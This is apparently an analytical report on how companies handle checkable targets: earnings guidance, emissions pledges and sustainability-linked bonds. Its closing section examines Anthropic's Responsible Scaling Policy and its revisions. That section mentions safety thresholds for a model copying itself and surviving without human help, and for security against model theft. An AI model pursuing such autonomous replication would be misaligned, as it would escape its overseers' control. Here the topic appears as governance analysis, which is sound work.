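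Dedicated guiders spent 4.8% of their assets a year on research, compared with 6.3% for occasional guiders. After controls for industry, size, growth prospects and other factors, the gap was 0.68% of assets, or more than a tenth of what occasional guiders spent. Profitability also grew more slowly at dedicated guiders. This is what critics of guidance would predict.

The raw gap in research spending was widest in healthcare, where dedicated guiders spent 9% of assets and occasional guiders spent 24%. That industry includes young drug companies with heavy research budgets and no profits to forecast, so part of the gap reflects what kind of company gives guidance. Cheng and colleagues controlled for some of these differences, and they do not claim that guidance caused the lower spending. Managers who already focus on the short term may both forecast often and spend little on research.

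Their figures on meeting forecasts also complicate the critics' story:

| Earnings that met or beat the consensus | Dedicated guiders | Occasional guiders |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus at the start of the quarter | 50% | 53% |
| Last consensus before the results | 86% | 75% |

Dedicated guiders, the companies that regularly issue quarterly guidance, did better than other companies against the late consensus forecast but not against the early one. If they had reached their targets by cutting research, the extra profit should have helped them against both. Their advantage appeared only because analysts lowered their forecasts during the quarter, which requires no cut in research. Managers can therefore use guidance to relieve the pressure to meet a number, as its defenders say.

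Houston and colleagues have the stronger design, because they compared each firm with its own past. They estimate that research spending rose by roughly 0.56% of assets over a year, close to the gap that Cheng and colleagues found. That is a reason to keep the short-termism argument open, but the estimate is weak evidence because it disappears under reasonable changes of method.

### Which explanation fits which firms

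Nearly nine tenths of the firms in Houston and colleagues' sample stopped guidance without announcing it, and poor performance best explains why. These firms had weaker earnings and faced more uncertainty than the few that announced their decision. They also lost about 0.6 analysts each on average, while the firms that announced had no significant loss. These differences are tentative because only 20 announcements came close enough to the actual change to include in the comparison.

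The firms that announced they were stopping were more varied. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 28% gave no reason. Among those that did, a quarter mentioned difficulty predicting earnings and 23% mentioned the long term. At least 13 firms pointed to what other companies were doing, including the medical equipment maker Datascope, which said in January 2003 that it was joining "other leading companies". Announcements peaked just after Coca-Cola's, and some weak firms may have waited for a respected one to make the decision look normal.

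A real change of policy is more plausible where new leaders had just arrived, and Houston and colleagues found recent leadership changes more often among firms that announced their decision to stop guidance. It is also plausible for Coca-Cola, which had a good record and confirmed that it was comfortable with analysts' expectations. Coca-Cola went further than many others by ending annual guidance too, which is consistent with an objection to all earnings forecasts. But a company with a long record of meeting expectations has a reputation to protect, so it may still stop guidance to avoid future misses.

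By October 2006, 68 of the 222 firms had resumed quarterly guidance, typically after six quarters without it. There was some evidence that they had fewer losses and better earnings growth during those quarters than the firms that did not resume. A recovery in profits would have given managers a strong reason to resume if they had stopped because they disliked publishing bad news, but little reason if they thought guidance harmed the business. Managers who had stopped because they could not predict earnings would also have had a strong reason to resume once they could.

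### From quarterly to annual forecasts

Only 31 of the 222 firms gave up annual guidance as well as quarterly guidance. In the smaller sample of 97 firms, 69 gave annual earnings or sales guidance both before and after they stopped quarterly guidance, and three started giving it afterwards. Houston and colleagues describe annual guidance as "largely curtailed", but by their count about three quarters of the firms still provided it.

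Surveys by the National Investor Relations Institute, a professional association, show a similar shift. Between late 2003 and early 2005, the share of companies giving any guidance fell only slightly, from 77% to 71%. Among companies that gave guidance, the share giving quarterly forecasts fell from 75% to 61%, while the share giving only annual forecasts rose from 16% to 28%. By 2007 the quarterly figure had fallen to 27%.

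Poor performance cannot easily explain a change on that scale, because most companies were not in trouble during those years. Imitation and public criticism of quarterly guidance seem more likely causes of the trend, even if failing companies were among the first to stop. The trend has continued among the largest companies, with an interruption in 2021. FCLTGlobal, which campaigns against quarterly guidance, reported in 2024 that companies issuing it made up 16% of the S&P 500 by market value, down from 24% in 2017.

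Managers have also come to forecast more than earnings. *Explaining Firms' Earnings Announcement Stock Returns...* reports that the number of financial items that managers and analysts forecast has risen sharply since 2001 in two large databases, though better data collection may account for some of the increase. Investors evidently took sales guidance and annual earnings guidance seriously, since both were among the news that best explained how share prices moved when companies reported results.

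An annual forecast is still a falsifiable target, but it gives outsiders fewer chances to see a miss. In Ciconte and colleagues' sample, 13.5% of results fell below the company's quarterly range. A company with that risk in each of four quarters would miss at least once in

1 − (1 − 0.135)⁴ ≈ 44%

of years, if the misses were independent. They probably cluster in bad years, which would make the true figure lower. With annual guidance there is only one result to compare, although managers have to look further ahead.

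Managers can also revise an annual forecast before the year's result is known. In the years before 2015, about 90% of companies with annual forecasts updated them at least once, and most of those did so every quarter. A company that forecasts $3.00 at the start of the year and cuts its forecast to $2.80 in the autumn can report $2.82 as a success. Readers will see the miss only if they check the first forecast.

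## Guidance withdrawn in the 2020 pandemic and never resumed

When firms announced in the early 2000s that they were ending quarterly guidance, their share prices fell by about 5% on average. The risk of such a fall could keep managers issuing forecasts long after they wanted to stop. Researchers normally can't tell how many managers are in this position, because reluctant and willing forecasts look the same. In the spring of 2020 this penalty largely disappeared, and researchers could see which firms used the opportunity to stop issuing guidance.

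### Why silence normally looks like bad news

Einhorn and Ziv explain the penalty in *Intertemporal Dynamics of Corporate Voluntary Disclosures* (2008), a theoretical model of companies that repeatedly decide whether to publish what they know. As Call and colleagues summarise the argument in their 2024 study of firms "stuck" with quarterly guidance, a company that forecasts its earnings also reveals that it can forecast them, so investors expect it to do so again. If it then publishes no forecast, they doubt that its managers have suddenly become unable to make one and suspect that the news is bad.

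An older model by Dye, from 1985, helps to show how large the penalty could be. As Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, describe it, some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so managers with bad news can pretend to be equally ignorant. Suppose a company's shares could be worth anything from $40 to $60, with every value equally likely, and that investors see a probability q that the managers cannot forecast. Managers who can forecast know the true value, and they reveal it only if it is above the price that the shares would fetch after silence. Investors anticipate this, and the price after silence settles at

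40 + 20 × √q / (1 + √q)

| Chance that managers cannot forecast | Share price after silence | Fall from the $50 average | Informed managers who stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $41.82 | 16% | 9% |
| 5% | $43.65 | 13% | 18% |
| 50% | $48.28 | 3% | 41% |
| 90% | $49.74 | 0.5% | 49% |

Einhorn and Ziv's argument implies that a long record of forecasts puts a company near the top of the table, where investors penalize silence heavily. A shock that makes earnings hard for nearly everyone to predict moves the company to the bottom, where investors barely penalize silence and managers with bad news can more easily hide it by saying nothing.

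Bertomeu and colleagues add that forecasting has costs that managers know and investors can only guess at. A manager forecasts only if the value of the shares, minus these costs, is at least the share price after silence. Suppose some managers have good news and know that their shares are worth $52, but regard the costs of forecasting as equivalent to $3 a share. Forecasting is then worth $49 a share to them. They forecast while the price after silence is $43.65 and stop once it rises to $49.74, provided that such companies are too rare to change those prices.

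Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to real management forecasts and estimated that the costs were high on average and varied widely between companies. The forecasts also included a lot of bad news, which simpler models with one fixed cost cannot explain.

Managers with good prospects may be unwilling to stop forecasting and wait for the results to prove investors wrong. According to research cited by Call and colleagues, even a temporary fall in the share price can attract a takeover bid or a lawsuit and hurt managers' pay and reputation. They also mention Apple, whose shares fell 7% in 2018 when it decided to stop disclosing how many iPhones it sold. One analyst said that "an abrupt loss of disclosure suggests weakness beyond one quarter". Investors were also worried about Apple's sales in emerging markets, so the lost disclosure explains only part of the fall.

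### The firms that did not come back

By late June 2020, more than 40% of the companies in the S&P 500 had withdrawn their guidance, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Call and colleagues cite. Two studies they also cite, Aaron and colleagues (2021) and Hope and colleagues (2022), both found that companies withdrew guidance because of economic uncertainty rather than poor performance, and that share prices did not fall in response.

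To find out which firms used the pandemic to stop giving guidance permanently, Call and colleagues started with 377 firms that had given quarterly EPS guidance in at least five of the eight quarters of 2018 and 2019. They kept the 312 that were still giving guidance just before the pandemic and stayed listed until the end of 2021. Of these, 132 kept giving guidance through the middle of 2020 and 180 suspended it. By the end of 2021, 110 of the 180 had resumed and 70 had not. Firms stopped giving guidance at more than three times the usual rate of the previous decade.

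The retailer Bath & Body Works and the healthcare company Abbott Laboratories had given guidance every quarter from the start of 2018. Bath & Body Works resumed in early 2021, while Abbott gave no quarterly guidance through the end of that year. But in January 2021 Abbott forecast annual EPS of at least $5.00, and in June it cut that to between $4.30 and $4.50. The study counts only quarterly EPS guidance, so some of the 70 firms had moved to a different falsifiable target instead of giving up targets.

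Call and colleagues expected the 70 firms to be those that had gained least from guidance or suffered most from it. They compared them with the 110 that resumed, using three measures from 2018 and 2019:

- **Meeting analysts' forecasts.** The 70 firms had met or beaten the consensus less often. The published correlations imply rates of roughly 79% for these firms and 87% for those that resumed, a difference of a little over half a quarter in eight.
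- **Meeting their own guidance.** There was no significant difference. On the main measure, which requires earnings to reach the upper bound of the range, the correlations imply rates of about 68% and 70%.
- **Investors' attention to quarterly results.** Trading rose more sharply around earnings announcements at the 70 firms, once Call and colleagues controlled for other differences. They take this as a sign that shareholders were fixated on short-term results.

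Analysts had also responded less to guidance from the 70 firms between 2015 and 2019. A few extreme forecasts may dominate that estimate, since the news in the typical forecast was tiny compared with the standard deviation. But the weaker response fits the finding about the consensus, because guidance cannot lower analysts' forecasts if analysts take little notice of it.

The result for firms' own guidance is the most relevant to whether organisations avoid targets they could be seen to miss. If managers had been waiting for a chance to escape their own failed forecasts, those with the worst records should have been the most likely not to resume guidance. When Call and colleagues counted only results below the lower bound as misses, the estimate was in that direction but still not significant. Houston and colleagues had found much the same among firms that stopped giving guidance in the early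 2000s. With 180 firms, neither study could reliably detect a small effect, but both suggest that missing analysts' forecasts bothers managers more than missing their own.

Firms with a higher risk of shareholder lawsuits were more likely to resume guidance, so fear of lawsuits does not explain the departures either. This result fits the earlier evidence that the threat of a lawsuit can encourage forecasting.

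### What the later returns show

If firms stop guidance to hide bad news, their shares should do badly once the news comes out. Call and colleagues therefore compared the share returns of firms that stopped in 2020 with those of firms that stopped between 2010 and 2019. The table shows returns relative to the whole market. The 12-month figures are approximate because they come from converting the study's regression coefficients.

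| Return after stopping | Stopped in 2020 | Stopped in 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 6 months | +15.9% | −2.2% |
| Median over 6 months | +9.5% | −6.4% |
| Average over 12 months | about +7% | about −7% |

Call and colleagues conclude that the firms that stopped giving guidance in 2020 were good performers that had long wanted to stop, and they describe the firms' earlier guidance as "involuntary" voluntary disclosure. On the whole, then, these firms were not concealing trouble.

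The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two groups stopped giving guidance in different years. The returns for 2020 cover the rebound from the pandemic, when shares in many smaller companies rose faster than those in the very large companies that dominate the market average. A better comparison would be with the 110 firms that suspended guidance at the same time and later resumed. If their shares did equally well, the returns would be little evidence of why the other 70 never resumed. About half of the advantage over the market had also disappeared by the end of the year.

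The term "good performers" also needs qualifying. The 70 firms' shares did better than investors expected in the middle of 2020, but that does not mean the firms were strong companies. Their sales had grown faster before the pandemic than those of the 110, but they were less profitable relative to their assets once Call and colleagues allowed for other differences, and they had missed analysts' forecasts more often.

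### Reluctance and its rivals

There is good evidence against the most obvious rival explanation, that the pandemic hit the 70 firms harder and left their managers still unable to forecast. The two groups were almost identical on the measures of pandemic exposure that Call and colleagues used. Exposure was somewhat linked to whether firms were still silent at the end of 2020, but this link had faded by the end of 2021, when general measures of economic uncertainty had also fallen. However, a company could have faced shortages or rising costs in 2021 that these measures did not capture.

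Managers may also have changed their minds. A manager who sincerely believed in quarterly guidance in 2019 might have suspended it, noticed that investors hardly complained, and decided that it was not worth the work of resuming. The firms that had gained least from guidance would be the most likely to reach this conclusion, so comparing them with the 110 cannot distinguish a change of mind from long-standing reluctance. In either case, fear of a penalty had kept managers giving guidance until they saw they could stop, though only the reluctant ones already knew they wanted to.

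Others may have used the pandemic as an occasion to switch from quarterly to annual forecasts, as firms had been doing for years. Some firms stop giving guidance every year, and at the usual rate, up to a third of the 70 would probably have stopped anyway.

Stopping did seem to bring some relief. Trading around earnings announcements fell at the 70 firms, compared with both their own past and other listed companies. But firms with unusually heavy trading in one period tend to move back towards the average in the next, so some of this decline would probably have happened even if they had kept forecasting.

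The firms that continued or resumed guidance are at least as informative as the 70 that did not. Of the 312 regular guiders, 242 either never suspended guidance or resumed it within about eighteen months. Most managers therefore chose to keep publishing a number they could miss, when they could have stopped with unusually little penalty. Some may have returned only because silence began to look suspicious again as conditions normalized, so the 70 may not include every reluctant forecaster. But the evidence does not suggest that most companies forecast against their will.

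### Withdrawing instead of widening

In the June 2021 survey by Call and colleagues, 44% of managers said that their company had retracted guidance because of the pandemic. Only 6% said that it had widened a range, although managers who were unsure about 2020 could have done this instead. The disruption was temporary for most, as 71% reported no lasting change to their guidance.

Managers withdrew guidance partly because an honest range would have been too wide to be useful. In the earlier example, managers expected EPS of $3.00 with a standard deviation of $0.10, so a range of $2.90 to $3.10 had a 68% chance of including actual EPS. If the standard deviation rose to $1.00, they would need a range of $2.00 to $4.00 for the same chance, and $1.00 to $5.00 for a 95% chance. Many managers in April 2020 also could not have estimated the standard deviation, because nobody knew how long shops and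 factories would stay closed.

A wide range would also have been awkward to publish. Investors might have focused on the lower bound of $1.00, and a competitor that said nothing would have avoided the headline. Many companies had also issued forecasts in January or February that their managers no longer believed, and withdrawing those forecasts was the quickest way to stop investors from relying on them.

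Even a very wide range gives investors some information. A company that forecasts EPS of $1.00 to $5.00 is telling them that it does not expect a loss, and anyone can check that later. Managers who could have ruled out a loss but chose to say nothing passed up an honest, falsifiable statement. The survey does not show how many were in that position, but it does show that managers under extreme uncertainty tend to stop giving guidance altogether instead of giving wider ranges.

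A company that withdraws guidance drops out of the earlier studies of precision just when its managers know least, so those studies probably understate how much less companies are willing to commit to when they are uncertain.

### Forecasting through the tariffs of 2025

Companies faced another sudden shock in April 2025, when President Trump announced tariffs on imports from almost every country and then paused many of them a week later. Their announcements show that they responded in several ways.

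Delta Air Lines forecast in January that its EPS for the year would exceed $7.35. On April 9 it declined to reaffirm that forecast, and it gave no new one for the year until July, when it forecast $5.25 to $6.25. General Motors told investors at the end of April to stop relying on its forecast of $13.7 billion to $15.7 billion in adjusted operating profit. Two days later it issued a new forecast of $10 billion to $12.5 billion. The new range was $0.5 billion wider, but its midpoint was almost $3.5 billion lower, so General Motors mainly changed the level of its forecast rather than its precision. In October it raised the forecast to between $12 billion and $13 billion.

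More unusually, United Airlines published two forecasts for the same year. It expected EPS of $11.50 to $13.50 if the economy stayed stable and $7.00 to $9.00 if there was a recession. Investors learned much more from these than they would have from no guidance, including how much United expected a recession to reduce its earnings. The two forecasts were also more useful than a single range of $7.00 to $13.50, because they separated what United knew about its own business from what it did not know about the economy.

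Outsiders can check a conditional forecast only if they can tell which condition came true. United's two ranges left a gap between $9.00 and $11.50, and in July it issued a new forecast of $9.00 to $11.00, almost entirely inside that gap. The economy had turned out to be somewhere between the two scenarios. An organisation that makes conditional promises can always say that the condition did not quite apply, unless it defines the condition as carefully as the outcome.

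These three companies show that withdrawing guidance was not the only option for a large company that could not predict government policy, though they do not show which response was most common.

### The proposal to report twice a year

American companies may soon be able to publish results, as well as forecasts, less often. On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting listed companies file one half-yearly report instead of the three quarterly ones now required alongside their annual report. A company would choose each year by ticking a box on its annual report, according to Orrick's *SEC proposes elective semiannual reporting option for public companies* (2026). In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) argued that rigid rules stopped companies and investors from deciding how often companies should report. He presented the change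 as a way to encourage companies to go public and stay public.

By August 8, an Ohio State University accounting professor had counted more than 170,000 original comment letters, of which 99.5% opposed the proposal, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. Campaigners had encouraged people to write, so the letters are not a representative sample of investors. One of the campaigns, Keep It Quarterly, says in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) that Atkins attributed the opposition to "a misunderstanding" and that the SEC intends to go ahead. In late November, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still described the change as a proposal and reported that a group of Wharton professors thought the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated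 the harms.

The CFA Institute, which called for an end to quarterly guidance in 2006, also opposes half-yearly filings, warning that they would leave investors less well informed (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*). The two positions are consistent because quarterly reports contain results, not forecasts, and outsiders need those results to check forecasts.

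Under the proposal, annual forecasts would be as easy to check as before, because companies would still publish audited annual accounts. Quarterly forecasts would be harder to check, because a company could still announce quarterly earnings voluntarily but would no longer have to file the quarterly accounts behind them. Investors would also have fewer chances during the year to see that an annual forecast was going wrong.

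Companies may be slow to adopt half-yearly reporting for the same reason that they hesitate to stop guidance. Governance Intelligence quotes an SEC commissioner, Hester Peirce, who expects some companies to keep reporting quarterly because their investors demand it or their peers do it. A lawyer, Michele Kloeppel, predicts that companies will be reluctant to switch until others have. The first company to switch would invite questions about what it did not want to show, and those questions would lose their force only if many companies switched together, just as many withdrew guidance together in 2020. *Should Directors Control Reporting Frequency?*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that managers should not make this decision because their incentives are distorted, and that public investors should have to approve any cut in how often a listed company reports.

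## Corporate emissions targets that came due in 2020

Companies that forecast their earnings know that they will be legally required to publish the result. Most countries had no such requirement for the greenhouse gas emissions targets that companies set in the 2010s, many of which came due in 2020. These targets usually had a number and a date, so outsiders could in principle check them, but investors were not waiting for the results on a set day, as they do for earnings.

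### How 1,041 targets ended

The main evidence comes from *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a study by Lu, Kim and Jiang published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2025. They used data from CDP, a non-profit to which companies report their emissions and targets. They found 1,041 companies that had set a 2020 target in an earlier year, then looked for the outcome in what those companies reported in 2020 or later.

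| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported meeting the target | 633 | 61% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8% |
| Reported no outcome | 320 | 31% |

The sample matters for the climate as well as for research on targets. According to Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets*, the companies' direct emissions came to 2.5 billion tons, around 5% of the annual global total. (Trellis accidentally swaps the numbers of companies that met and missed their targets.)

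Lu and colleagues call the 320 targets without an outcome "disappeared". Companies had postponed them, erased them or done both. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, which announced in 2017 that it would cut its carbon intensity (emissions relative to output or revenue) by about 17% between 2013 and 2020. Finnair did not mention this target in its financial statements in 2020. It had instead set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

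Among companies that reported an outcome, 88% had met their target, but the 320 that reported none had done much worse. Of those 320, 117 had promised to cut their total emissions, and the researchers estimated from emissions data that 63% of the 117, or about 74 companies, had missed their targets. Counting these, at least 162 companies missed their targets, nearly twice as many as reported doing so.

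About 43 of the 117 companies dropped a target they would have met, so embarrassment cannot explain every dropped target. Some of these companies may have replaced an old target with a harder one, as Finnair did.

The high success rate among companies that reported may also mean that their targets were easy. Investors can judge whether EPS guidance is cautious by comparing it with the analyst consensus, but there is no such consensus for emissions. The pandemic also cut travel and production in 2020, which probably helped some companies meet targets for their total emissions.

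### Misses that few people noticed

Companies that told CDP about a miss rarely told a wider audience. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that had failed. Only 26 reports disclosed that the company had not fully met its target, and only 16 used explicit words such as "missing". None of the 88 companies issued a press release about the miss, while the researchers found 12 about targets that companies had met.

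Journalists covered three of the 88 misses, all at companies that had admitted them in their own reports. The researchers found no coverage of the disappeared targets and only 14 news articles about the 633 companies that met their targets.

Lu and colleagues found no significant reaction in share prices or trading volume when companies missed their targets, and no significant harm to the tone of press coverage or to environmental ratings. These companies also did not face significantly more shareholder proposals. By contrast, managers who miss their earnings guidance expect to lose credibility and see their share price fall.

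The sample was too small to detect a modest fall in share prices. In a later study of 2,417 announcements by the same researchers, five-day returns had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, judging by the published averages and test statistics. With about 90 companies, the standard error would be

4.0 / √90 ≈ 0.4 percentage points

so the average fall would have to be about 0.8% to pass the usual threshold. The study could therefore have overlooked a small penalty, but probably not one like the 4.8% fall at firms that announced an end to quarterly guidance.

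The results also do not show how investors would treat a miss that made the news, because investors cannot react to a miss they have not heard about. Trellis describes two companies, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, that acknowledged their misses and had them reported in headlines. Both companies' shares then fell relative to the market, and both later received shareholder proposals on environmental matters. Two cases prove little, but if companies suffer only when they admit a miss, they have a good reason not to disclose one.

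### What companies gain from announcing a target

New targets attracted much more attention than old ones. Companies publicised them, journalists covered them widely, and companies that set them received more favourable press and better scores from agencies that rate environmental performance. Lu and colleagues conclude that companies are rewarded for setting targets but not held accountable for the outcomes.

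In *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) used a language model to find 2,417 target announcements in news headlines from 2006 to 2023. The companies' share prices fell by an average of 0.235% over five days, after adjustment for wider market movements. Only slightly more than half of the announcements drew a negative reaction, and researchers disagree about whether the average reaction is positive or negative.

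The fall was about 0.6 percentage points larger at companies whose emissions data had passed a relatively thorough outside review, and about 0.5 points larger at those with a long record of publishing such data. Companies with stronger credentials of this kind also cut their emissions intensity significantly more than others did after announcing a target.

One interpretation is that investors expect a company to spend money on its target only if outsiders can see the result. But companies that pay for outside reviews may already be more committed to cutting emissions.

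Executive pay may matter too. Among companies whose shares fell on the announcement, only those that tied executive pay to environmental or social performance later cut intensity significantly. A target can therefore have consequences inside a company even if the public never learns the outcome.

### Targets that outsiders can check and targets that they do check

The four questions show where emissions targets differ from guidance.

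| Question | Annual earnings guidance | Emissions targets for 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What outcome? | Profit per share | A percentage cut from an earlier year, in total emissions or in intensity |
| By what date? | The end of the financial year | 2020, often several years away |
| Who checks? | Auditors examine the accounts, and investors and analysts compare them with the forecast | Usually nobody, unless the company reports the outcome itself |
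| What follows a miss? | Lost credibility and often a lower share price | No significant penalty on average |

Outsiders can in principle check any falsifiable target, but they will do so only if they have the data and a reason to look. Companies announce in advance when they will publish their earnings, and thousands of investors have money at stake. To study emissions targets, Lu and colleagues had to get data from CDP under an agreement that prevents them from naming the companies whose targets disappeared. CDP has since removed a search function that let the public see a small number of company responses.

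As with earnings guidance, companies that didn't report the outcome of their emissions targets often had bad news, at least where the researchers could estimate the result. But few people had noticed that the companies hadn't reported an outcome.

Exact wording therefore does not by itself make a company accountable, and an exact target can carry little risk if nobody checks the outcome. More than a thousand companies set dated emissions targets, some of them years in advance, even though many companies will not forecast next quarter's profit. This complicates the view that organisations avoid falsifiable targets. Managers' willingness to set a target seems to depend more on the likely consequences of missing it than on how exact it is.

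Lu and colleagues suggest fixed dates for companies to announce their emissions, like those for earnings, so that journalists and investors know when to pay attention. An outside review of the data is not enough, because reviewers confirm that the figures are sound but do not say whether the company is on course to meet its target. Tonello (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that about seven in ten S&P 500 companies had such a review in 2024 for their direct emissions and those from the electricity they buy.

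### Moving the target before the date arrives

Companies can also avoid a visible miss by changing a target early, much as they revise annual earnings guidance during the year. Analysts quickly notice a cut in earnings guidance, whereas changes to climate targets are easy to overlook. Tatlow (2026), in *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target*, gives examples from the Net Zero Tracker, a database of climate pledges:

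- The bank UBS delayed a 2025 target by ten years, on page 44 of a sustainability report.
- Shell dropped a target for 2035 and loosened one for 2030, in small print on page 49. It did print the old figures for comparison.
- HSBC replaced its 2030 net zero target for its own operations, travel and supply chain with a 40% cut, and moved the net zero date to 2050. It announced this on a web page, saying that it had "revisited" the target.

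A company can have good reasons to change a target, such as better data or a delayed technology. Readers can judge those reasons only if they know the target has changed.

More changes may follow as 2030 approaches. Tonello reports that 58% of S&P 500 companies with targets for their direct emissions had flat or rising emissions between 2021 and 2025. These companies could still meet their targets, since emissions can fall late if a company replaces a few large plants. But in a poll by The Conference Board, Tonello's organisation, only 24% of sustainability executives were confident about most of their targets.

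Many companies have also adopted targets that nobody can test for decades. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, studied 1,972 large companies, mostly in high-emission industries. The number with a long-term net zero target, typically for 2050, rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. They compared how emissions changed after companies adopted a target with how they changed at similar companies that had not, and found little evidence of large or immediate cuts.

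Dietz and Hastreiter's estimates mostly pointed towards gradual cuts, but were imprecise. Companies also improved some of their more demanding management practices, often starting shortly before they adopted a target. Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that the targets are neither purely symbolic nor immediately transformative. A company that sincerely intends to reach net zero may also wait for cheaper technology or clearer government policy. For the first several years, outsiders could not easily distinguish it from a company that intends to do nothing.

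### Bonds that penalise a miss

Some companies have issued sustainability-linked bonds, which typically oblige the borrower to pay investors more interest if it misses a stated target. The Italian energy company Enel issued the first in 2019. WBCSD, a business association, describes a later €1 billion Enel bond whose terms answer all four questions. Enel had to emit no more than 148 grams of greenhouse gases per kilowatt-hour by the end of 2023. An outside expert would report on the figure, and missing the target would raise the interest rate by 0.25 percentage points.

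Enel missed the target and blamed the European energy crisis, but still had to pay extra interest on the affected bonds. Bloomberg's *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* puts the total at about €83 million. Jo Richardson of the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, a research organisation, told IPE (2025) that these bonds also commit companies to reporting their progress, and that without that commitment some might not tell investors how they were doing.

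Companies that issue such bonds do seem to cut emissions faster. Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* that, after issuing the bonds, these companies reduced their carbon intensity about 7 percentage points a year faster than other companies did, a large difference given that the average decline was about 6% a year. But companies choose whether to issue these bonds, and those that already plan to cut emissions are the least likely to incur the penalty.

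In Berrada and colleagues' theoretical model, a penalty changes a company's behaviour only if it is large enough relative to the cost of meeting the target. Many penalties may be too small, or investors may pay too much for the bonds. In 36% of the issues for which they estimated a fair price, investors paid more than the bond would have been worth even if the company were certain to miss its target. By that estimate, the company could have missed its target, paid the penalty and still borrowed more cheaply than with an ordinary bond.

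A contract does not guarantee that the company will report on time, either. In *Binding Commitments and Credit Spreads in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, Long, Mohaddes and Ul Haq studied more than 800 bonds issued between 2019 and 2025 and analysed 419 cases in which an issuer first missed the deadline for a required progress report. Where they could determine a bond's status for a given year, the company had missed its target or was behind schedule 58% of the time. A manager at the investment firm PIMCO was more positive, telling Sustainable Investor that most bonds with a 2025 test date were on track. He was speaking only of that group, so the two accounts could both be right.

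Long and colleagues also found that companies borrowed more cheaply if their bonds included a penalty clause, but larger penalties did not systematically reduce borrowing costs further. After the bonds were issued, their prices reacted little when a company failed to report on time or reported poor progress. Investors seem to have accepted lower returns in exchange for the promise of a penalty when they bought the bonds, but focused much less on whether the company was meeting its target.

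## Anthropic's safety policy from 2023 to 2026, compared with other AI firms' policies

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. It usually consists of conditional promises that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will put certain safeguards in place before it trains or releases the model. Issuers of sustainability-linked bonds also make conditional promises, but an AI developer usually decides for itself whether the condition is met, and it owes nobody money if it breaks the promise.

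Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic's policy has since gone through nine versions. The company publishes a log of what it changed and why, so outsiders can track individual promises across versions.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels. Level 2 covered the models of the time. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping somebody make a biological weapon. It would also reach level 3 if it had a 50% success rate on tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like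 thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Each level required stricter safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training if tests showed that a model was close to the next level and the safeguards were not ready. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming British proposals on the subject, called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

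Anthropic would test models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that a model would have needed without any improvement in training methods. It aimed to set the tests so that they would give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that only just avoided a warning could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of

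6 / 4 = 1.5

This promise was exact by the standards of the field, but Anthropic left itself several ways to change or relax it. If it decided a test had been too cautious, it could write a new one and resume training. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body. Anthropic also said it might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly.

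### Changes before the promises came due

Anthropic revised many of the precise requirements within two years, according to the log in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024 it lengthened the three-month interval between tests to six months, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly. It replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates, saying the science was not mature enough to justify a precise figure. It also replaced its reliance on tests set in advance with a requirement for a general argument that a model was far from the danger level.

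In 2023 Anthropic promised to define tests for level 4 before it trained any level-3 model. It dropped this promise on March 31, 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels. In the same revision, it did part of the promised work by defining some more advanced abilities that would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic activated its level-3 safeguards for the first time in May 2025, so it withdrew the promise only weeks before outsiders could have asked whether it had kept it.

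Also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its level-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of users bypassing the safeguards, not a few employees stealing a model.

These revisions resemble companies' loosening of emissions targets before the target date, but Anthropic listed its changes in one place and gave reasons, while some of those companies put theirs deep inside long reports. Not every change weakened the policy. In 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research, and this later became the most closely watched part of the policy. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also kept the central promise, "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

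### Version 3.0 and the reasons for it

Anthropic changed this on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy, which separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the more demanding measures are recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might consider a pause in other situations, without promising one. Outsiders would struggle to show that either condition had been met, because that depends on what Anthropic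 knows about competitors' unreleased models.

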